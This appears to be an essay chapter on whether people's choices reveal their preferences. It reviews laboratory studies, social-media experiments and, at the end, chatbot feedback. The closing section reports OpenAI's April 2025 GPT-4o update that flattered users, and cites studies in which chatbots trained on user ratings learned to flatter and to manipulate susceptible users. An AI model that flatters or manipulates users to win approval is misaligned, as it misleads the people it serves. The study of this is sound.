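Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used a survey that had questioned 2,390 Americans three times, roughly nine years apart. At the second survey, participants rated their current life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years' time. Compared with their ratings at the third survey, 37.7% had predicted the amount of change accurately, 26.4% had expected too much and 35.9% too little. Harris and Busseri stress that most people were either accurate or expected too much change, but more people expected too little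 than too much. However, most of those who expected too little had predicted no change at all, and some of them may have been just as satisfied at the third survey but given a slightly different number.

Quoidbach and his co-authors defended their view in a comment, *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020). Busseri and Harris stood by their own conclusion in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020). Life satisfaction is in any case a poor substitute for preferences, since a person can be equally satisfied at 40 and at 50 while wanting different things. A direct test would compare people's forecasts of their preferences with the preferences they later report. The HorizonBench surveys contain both, but cover 12 weeks instead of ten years.

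## Laboratory experiments on choice, reasons and indecision

Repeated surveys can show that people's answers change, but rarely why. In the laboratory, experimenters can ask someone what she expects from each option as she chooses, point out that her choices break a rule she accepts, or let her avoid choosing.

### Choosing what would make one happier

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) presented hypothetical choices to 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. In one choice, a job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but leaves time for only six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with their lives.

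The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. The disagreements mostly went in one direction:

| Decision | Who answered | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | Patients | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | National sample | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income | Students | 23% | 1% |
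| A career one loves or a practical one | Students | 35% | 3% |
| A sociable college or a selective one | Students | 22% | 3% |
| An apple or an orange | Students | 3% | 2% |

The figures for students exclude those who expected to be equally happy either way. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured the higher-paying option more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

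Noisy answers can't easily explain this pattern. If one question were harder to answer than the other, its answers would be closer to an even split in every scenario. But among the patients, the choices were closer to even in some scenarios, and the predictions were closer in others. However, asking each person both questions may have exaggerated the gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it. The average gap fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4 when different people answered each question.

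The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, the other aspects alone explained 21%, and all of them together explained 41%. Happiness was by far the best single predictor, and the others added little on average. They mattered more in the career decision, where including them raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 37%. Across all scenarios, the aspects that added most were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status.

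Some psychologists would count it as a mistake to choose an option that you expect to make you less happy. Only 7% of the students said that any such choices they had made were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists are instead misinterpreting what people want. A sense of purpose could be good for someone without making her happier. Her choice would then be better evidence of her welfare than her predicted happiness. But if she chose for her family's sake, she may have given up some of her own good, like the daughter who stays at home to nurse her father.

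Benjamin and colleagues also asked many participants which option they would want themselves to choose. In 28% of cases, this was not the option they said they would choose. Sen's rankings of rankings were meant to represent this kind of conflict, which a record of choices doesn't show. Temptation may explain some of these cases, but excluding them didn't change the main results.

All of these choices were hypothetical. In a 2014 paper, the same group studied a real decision by surveying American medical students shortly after they had ranked the hospital programmes where they wanted to train. The students' rankings again implied different trade-offs than their predictions of well-being did. Both studies compare choices with expected happiness, so neither shows whether people would have been happier with a different option.

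### Revising choices that break a rule

Economists have long argued about whether people who break the rules of rational choice are making mistakes or have good reasons. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people judge their own violations. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first read a series of rules, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose among gambles designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Afterwards, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

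On average, about 85% of participants accepted each of the six standard rules. To check that people weren't just agreeing with the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10% accepted these. But participants who had accepted a standard rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When they saw the conflicts, they responded as follows:

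| Rule | Conflicts | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing other options should not change the choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Preferences should be transitive | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| The same question should get the same answer | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Changing an outcome that both gambles share should not matter | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
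| Mixing both gambles with the same third one should not matter | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| A gamble with better odds of winning more should be preferred | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All the opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people made some other revision. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a revision that removes the conflict as evidence that the original decision was a mistake. Their notion of a mistake is broader than Bernheim and Rangel's, which requires the person to have misunderstood her options. Here she may have understood each gamble and overlooked only how her choices related to each other.

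The first rule is contraction consistency, which Erna breaks when she politely refuses the last apple. People readily corrected violations of this rule when the options were gambles, but politeness is not a reason to choose one gamble over another, so the result doesn't show that Erna would want to correct her choice.

Pooling the rules also hides large differences between them. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to account for the same person contributing several conflicts. They found only two standard rules, contraction consistency and transitivity, that people changed their choices to fit significantly more often than they changed them to fit the opposite rule. They then repeated the experiment online for contraction consistency alone, with 451 new participants, and confirmed the original results, though with smaller effects.

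For some of the other rules, the data are too sparse to show much either way. People changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with the rule about giving the same answer twice and in 43% of conflicts with its opposite, but the second figure comes from only seven conflicts. The evidence against the rule about mixing gambles is stronger. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with it, and to fit its opposite in 31% of conflicts with that. At least for this rule, many revisions may show only that people tend to go along with whatever rule is on the screen.

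Another objection is that the experiment showed people rules without showing them any reason to break one. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used gambles where breaking a rule could spare someone regret. In this example, a single random draw decides what both gambles pay:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
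| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the rule about better odds favours the first. However, someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of winning nothing and finding out that the second would have paid €30. She might accept slightly worse odds to avoid this.

Herweg and colleagues also removed the opposite rules, which may have made the standard ones look more sensible by comparison. They let everyone revise their decisions, whether or not those decisions conflicted. With these changes, acceptance of the four rules ranged from about 40% to 83%. The main analysis covers 237 participants, each judged on all four rules. In about a quarter of these cases, people broke a rule and either corrected their choices and endorsed the rule, which Herweg and colleagues call a mistake, or kept breaking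 it and rejected it, which they call an intentional violation. About 70% of these violations were intentional.

That figure probably includes some people who didn't bother to revise. A participant who had never accepted the rule, broke it, and then left everything unchanged counts as an intentional violator, whether she thought hard about it or just wanted to finish. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, a participant who also changed nothing would have left a conflict in place and been counted in neither category.

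The two experiments' results also conflict less than their main findings suggest, because Herweg and colleagues did not test contraction consistency, where the evidence that violations are mistakes is strongest. The results do conflict on transitivity, since Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants mostly corrected their violations, while Herweg and colleagues found more intentional violations than mistakes. Whether people stand by a choice may depend on the particular gambles and on whether they can see a reason for it, so a learner can't assume that every inconsistency in a person's choices is an error the person would want to fix.

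### Defending a choice one did not make

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw an accurate record of their choices, but a 2005 study by the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues misled participants about what they had chosen. The study showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps.

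In most of the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. These explanations were about as specific and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness. They later found something similar with moral opinions. They secretly reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire, and most participants accepted at least one reversed answer.

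A detail of a face that someone rejected can't be her reason for choosing the other one. This demonstration is clearer than Norton's hiring experiment, where participants may have known their real motive and hidden it. The participants choosing faces had no motive to hide, and seem to have worked out a plausible reason from the photograph in front of them. However, the faces belonged to strangers and little depended on the choice. The results don't show that someone would fail to notice being given the wrong lunch, or that people always invent their reasons.

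Together, the two kinds of experiment suggest that the reasons people give are more useful for predicting what they would accept on reflection than for explaining what they did. Suppose the canteen customer says she gave up stew because of the cattle. She may have inferred this from the record of her choices, as an outsider would. But if she goes back to stew when the canteen finds a better supplier, the reason matters to her now, whatever caused her to switch in week eleven. An observer can therefore test a stated reason without knowing whether it explains her past choices.

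Asking for reasons can also change the preference. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same faces again after a swap. Participants became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected but believed they had chosen. If an ordering app wrongly told a customer that she usually had lentils, she might come to like them, and her later choices would then seem to confirm the app's claim.

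This is a risk for programs that show people what they have inferred, such as the one by Wojtowicz and colleagues, although people's corrections did improve that program's predictions. Designers could measure the risk by occasionally showing a statement they know is wrong and counting how often people reject it.

### Measuring indecision

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had to pick a gamble each time, so some of their inconsistent choices may have been between gambles they couldn't rank. Other experimenters have tried to measure how often people can't rank two options. The main difficulty is distinguishing this from indifference, since someone who is indifferent may also pick either option.

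One way to study indecision is to let people postpone a choice. In a 2006 working paper, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer offered people choices between gambles and sure sums of money. Participants sometimes postponed a choice to a later session even when delaying cost them a little money. Someone who is indifferent and expects to remain so has no reason to pay for a delay, because she would be equally happy with either option now.

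But someone whose preferences may change does have a reason. Suppose the canteen customer rates stew and lentils at 5 today. She thinks that by next week she will rate stew at either 4 or 6, with equal probability, and lentils still at 5. If she has to order next week's lunch now, she can expect a rating of 5. If she waits, she can take whichever she then likes better, for an expected rating of

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5

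Waiting is therefore worth up to half a point to her, although she is exactly indifferent today. Paying to postpone a choice can be a sign of incomplete preferences, expected change, or hope that more thought will help.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from the standard model mainly because they sometimes hesitated, rather than because they chose inconsistently. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences described most of them better than one with a complete ranking. There was also some evidence that people who had to choose learned what they preferred during the experiment, without receiving any new information. If so, some preferences were missing because people had not yet formed them, and a forced choice early in a record of choices is less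 informative than a later one.

Experimenters can also let people leave the choice to chance. Suppose a participant can either bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of colours, or take a ticket with a known chance of winning the same prize. The experimenter raises the ticket's chance of winning from 40% to 60% in small steps. If the participant is indifferent at 50%, she should prefer the ticket at 51%. So if she leaves the choice to a coin at 45%, 50% and 55%, the small-improvement argument implies that she can't be indifferent each time.

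Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested whether uncertainty makes people's preferences incomplete. In the underlying theory, a person considers several estimates of the odds reasonable and prefers one bet to another only if it is better under all of them. About half of the participants made choices that conflicted with every model that combines complete preferences with certainty independence. Under this assumption, someone who prefers one bet to another will still prefer it when both are mixed with the same sure prize in the same proportion.

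The result could therefore mean either that these people couldn't rank the bets or that they had a complete ranking that violates certainty independence, for instance because they liked to spread their risk by randomising. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* does rule out some other explanations, including mistakes, distorted perceptions of the odds, and an inability to notice small differences between options, which can look just like incomplete preferences.

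In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) used participants' choices to estimate their preferences over gambles, and paid them according to the estimate instead of the choices themselves. In an ordinary experiment, a participant who can't decide between two gambles loses nothing by guessing. Under this scheme, a guess could distort the estimate that determines her pay, so she has a reason to admit that she can't rank them. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 39% of participants did so, and that this was distinct from indifference.

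Nielsen and Rigotti also tested whether people were undecided because they didn't know the odds. The figure stayed about the same among people who were certain of their beliefs, and when everyone knew the odds. They conclude that most of the incompleteness came from imprecise tastes. That makes the result more relevant to the canteen customer, who knows what is on offer and may still have no ranking of the dishes. But the gambles all pay in money, so the 39% is not an estimate of how often people are undecided between careers, or between a hearty lunch and a light one.

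Indifference is common too. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function and liked at least two different goods equally, typically with more than three such pairs. If they had been allowed only one item per menu, an observer could have mistaken some of these ties for strict preferences, and a switch between two equally liked items for a change of mind.

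## Evidence from social media and AI assistants in use

Video platforms record billions of choices, compared with the few dozen a participant makes in a laboratory, but they rarely ask users anything, while an experimenter can ask about each choice. Platform engineers infer what people want largely from how long they watch, which works only if people keep watching because they value the videos.

### A user with two selves

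*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, while she is hoping that he will move it out of her reach. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, he could refill it with less worry, although in both cases he sees only an empty bowl.

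Their model applies this to a feed of videos. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, there is a probability p that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Each video gives the reflective self an average value of v until she has had enough, and nothing after that. The probability that she still wants more after any given video is q. Watching a video also costs her W, the value of what she could have done instead. On average, then,

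length of session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the videos she wants, and the second covers those she watches only because she can't stop. The reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app if the value is below zero.

Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so she wants ten videos on average:

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Unwanted videos | Length of session | Value to the reflective self |
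|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 if she opened the app | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions become 40% longer and lose 80% of their value. At 0.9 she stops using the app, which an engineer who took longer sessions as a sign of a happier user would not have predicted. The platform could also have reached 14 videos by offering things that held her interest for longer. With no impulsive viewing, a session of the same length would be worth 7 to her instead of 1.

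Videos that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable, so more pull isn't always worse. If v were 1.5 + 0.4 × p, her sessions would be most valuable at p = 0.5, where they would be worth 6. A platform that maximised viewing would raise p to about 0.9, where she would watch nearly 19 videos per session and gain nothing. Viewing time can mislead even without an impulsive self, for instance when someone has to watch a long series of repair videos because nobody made a short one.

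A platform needs other evidence to find out which kind of content it has. It could survey people after sessions of different lengths. If the impulse to continue tends to outlast a user's interest (p is greater than q), sessions eventually become less valuable as they get longer. The platform could also ask how many videos people had meant to watch. A user who wanted 10 on average and watched 14 has a p of 0.8. However, minimising regretted time would be a poor goal, because an app that nobody opened would meet it perfectly.

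Behaviour outside the session is also evidence of what users want. If a change to the feed makes sessions longer but fewer people come back, the extra viewing was probably unwanted. The same is true if many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, or if more of them choose to add breaks to their feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer who draws such conclusions needs some prior idea of what a break or autoplay does to people.

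They also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Economists dispute the same assumption in work on present bias, and a survey can't test it if only the reflective self answers. A defender of revealed preference could accept the model and point out that the reflective self decides whether to open the app. That decision does show that the reflective self expects the session to be worth something, but not that a longer session would be worth more, which is what the engineers infer.

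### A month without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They first asked what payment each user would require, then randomly chose whom to pay from those who would do it for less than $102.

Deactivation freed about an hour a day on average. People spent more time with family and friends, and also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their well-being, measured by an index of survey answers, rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. After the four weeks, they used Facebook less than the comparison group and valued it less.

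The fall in participants' valuations of Facebook has at least two possible explanations. They may have overestimated how much they would miss it, in which case their earlier choices were based on an error that a month without it corrected. Or the habit may have weakened, so that they now wanted Facebook less. The experiment doesn't distinguish a corrected error from a changed preference. It also provides little evidence about collective traps, because most of the participants' friends kept their accounts.

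Defenders of revealed preference can reasonably reply that most participants went back to Facebook after trying life without it, so their better-informed choices still indicate that it was worth something to them. The well-being index also leaves out things people may care about, such as keeping up with the news.

### Limits that people set for themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a later trial that tested more directly for conflicts within a person. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The trial covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each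 app, which took effect the next day.

The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after they ended, participants who had been paid still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Past use therefore affects how much people want to use the apps later. In a drift model, this would be a change in preference, while Stigler and Becker would say that tastes had stayed the same and accumulated experience had changed.

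Participants knew about this effect, since they predicted fairly accurately how much less they would use the apps after the payments stopped. They learned of the payments three weeks in advance, so anyone who took the habit into account would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the study's model predicts for such people, and may have been zero. They seem to have known about the habit but ignored it when choosing, like Bernheim and Rangel's American visitors crossing a British road.

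The limits provide the clearest evidence of temptation. They were optional, but 78% of those with the tool set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the last weeks of the study. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, much like the hypothetical canteen customer who would pay to have stew taken off the menu.

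The study's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate comes from a model, unlike the 22-minute reduction, which was observed. In the model, giving in today also strengthens tomorrow's habit, and the result depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how fast habits fade. The sample consisted of volunteers early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. Unprompted users would probably set fewer limits.

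Setting a limit is also a choice, so a defender of revealed preference can count it as evidence. But a person who sets a limit on Monday and resents it on Tuesday is making conflicting choices about the same evening, and an observer still has to decide which choice counts. Another reply is that the problem is far from universal. In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. In their model, self-control problems account for less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

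People can also overuse something and still be better off with it. The brief puts the total cost of overuse to American users at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value users get from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing engaging features, which make people want to allow themselves more time in future, from addictive ones, which make them want to limit it. Both increase viewing. A platform could test a new feature by checking whether users who get it set tighter limits for the following week. However, people who don't foresee their own temptation would see no need for tighter limits.

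### A product its users would rather not have

A person may have no self-control problem, make no mistake and still use a platform she wishes nobody used. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this in experiments with American college students, using real money. They asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and what it would be worth to them if the others at their university deactivated too.

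In the 2023 draft of the paper, students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. The average student was therefore $28 worse off than on a campus without TikTok. A standard calculation would treat the $59 as TikTok's value to a student, even though it reflects the disadvantage of being the only one left out.

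Such a student ranks the three situations as follows, from best to worst:

1. Nobody uses TikTok.
2. Everybody uses it.
3. Everybody except her uses it.

On an ordinary day she can choose only between the second and the third. Opening the app correctly reveals that she prefers the second, but it would be a mistake to infer that she is glad TikTok exists. Baber made a similar point about women making the best of a bad situation.

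This is a collective trap, and it can arise without anyone making an error or changing their preferences. It also leaves revealed preference theory intact, because the researchers discovered the trap by offering students a choice they don't normally have and observing what they would pay. The usual measure of a product's value fails here because it takes everyone else's use as given. Some of the large estimates of what platforms are worth to their users rely on that measure, so they give less reassurance that people aren't overusing the platforms.

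The averages don't show how students differ. According to Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 draft, a large share of each platform's active users would prefer that it didn't exist, which leaves others who would miss it. Students at one university also share more of their social life than most adults do, so being left out may do less harm in other groups.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

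Platforms also use engagement to decide which posts to show. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, contrast revealed preferences with "considered" ones, meaning what people would choose with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Their example is people who deplore online outrage but still respond to it.

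Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues measured this gap on Twitter in early 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of about 800 users, they collected posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm had selected and the newest posts from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

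Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, but they did not prefer the political posts it chose. Those posts were more often angry and hostile to the other side, and users said the posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. This shows a conflict between what people respond to and what they say they want, and temptation is a plausible cause. The study measured each person at only one point in time, so it can't show that anyone's preferences changed.

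A defender of revealed preference could doubt the survey answers. Respondents give up nothing by saying they would rather not see angry posts, and it sounds good to say so. People may also want to know what their opponents are saying even if they don't enjoy it, just as many of Benjamin and colleagues' participants chose options they didn't expect to make them happiest.

But engagement is also an imperfect test of preference. Someone who replies to an insulting post has chosen to reply instead of ignoring it, but she could not choose whether it appeared on her screen. A platform could get closer to a revealed preference by letting people pick between feeds and observing which one they keep after a month.

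Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the posts they had collected to see what a feed ranked by users' stated preferences would contain. It would have less anger and hostility, but it might also show people fewer posts from the other side. Nobody used the new feed. Lazar and colleagues would go further and have a language model choose posts according to goals that each user describes in words. This would let people state reasons as well as preferences, but they argue for the idea without reporting a trial.

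### A chatbot that flattered its users

Chatbots receive more explicit feedback than most feeds, because users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

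The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably added to the flattery because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not report how the model would have behaved without the ratings.

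Before the release, a small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, though none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

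A person can like each flattering answer without wanting a chatbot that flatters. Suppose someone shows a chatbot ten business plans, two of them good, because she wants help choosing one. She may enjoy hearing that any one of them is brilliant, but if the chatbot praises all ten, its praise can't help her choose. Ratings of single answers can therefore miss her preference between an honest assistant and a flattering one, because that preference is about how the assistant answers in general.

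The episode is therefore best described as an error in interpreting approval, made by the company and perhaps by users who believed the praise. A defender of revealed preference could fairly add that OpenAI was watching users' reactions when it decided to withdraw the update, so broader evidence from users helped correct what the ratings had missed. But this worked because the flattery was obvious. Measuring long-term satisfaction would not be a complete safeguard against subtler influence, because a system can raise satisfaction by changing the person who reports it.

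In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. Flattering answers made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

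The participants were real people, and their ratings would have rewarded the model for influencing them. But the experiments measured intentions soon after a conversation. Someone who becomes less willing to apologise may have formed a false belief about who was at fault, and could change her mind again after talking to a friend.

Simulations provide evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation that looks deliberate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from users played by other language models. Even when only 2% of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. An average rating across all users would hardly reveal this. Because the researchers decided how the susceptible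 users would respond, the result shows that such training can lead to manipulation, but not how often this happens to real people.

OpenAI's accounts of the April update don't report whether it changed what anyone wanted, and a few days would have been too short a time to tell much. To test for lasting influence, researchers could randomly assign people to more or less flattering assistants for several months, ask them about the same preferences before and after, and ask again some time after everyone had switched to the same assistant.
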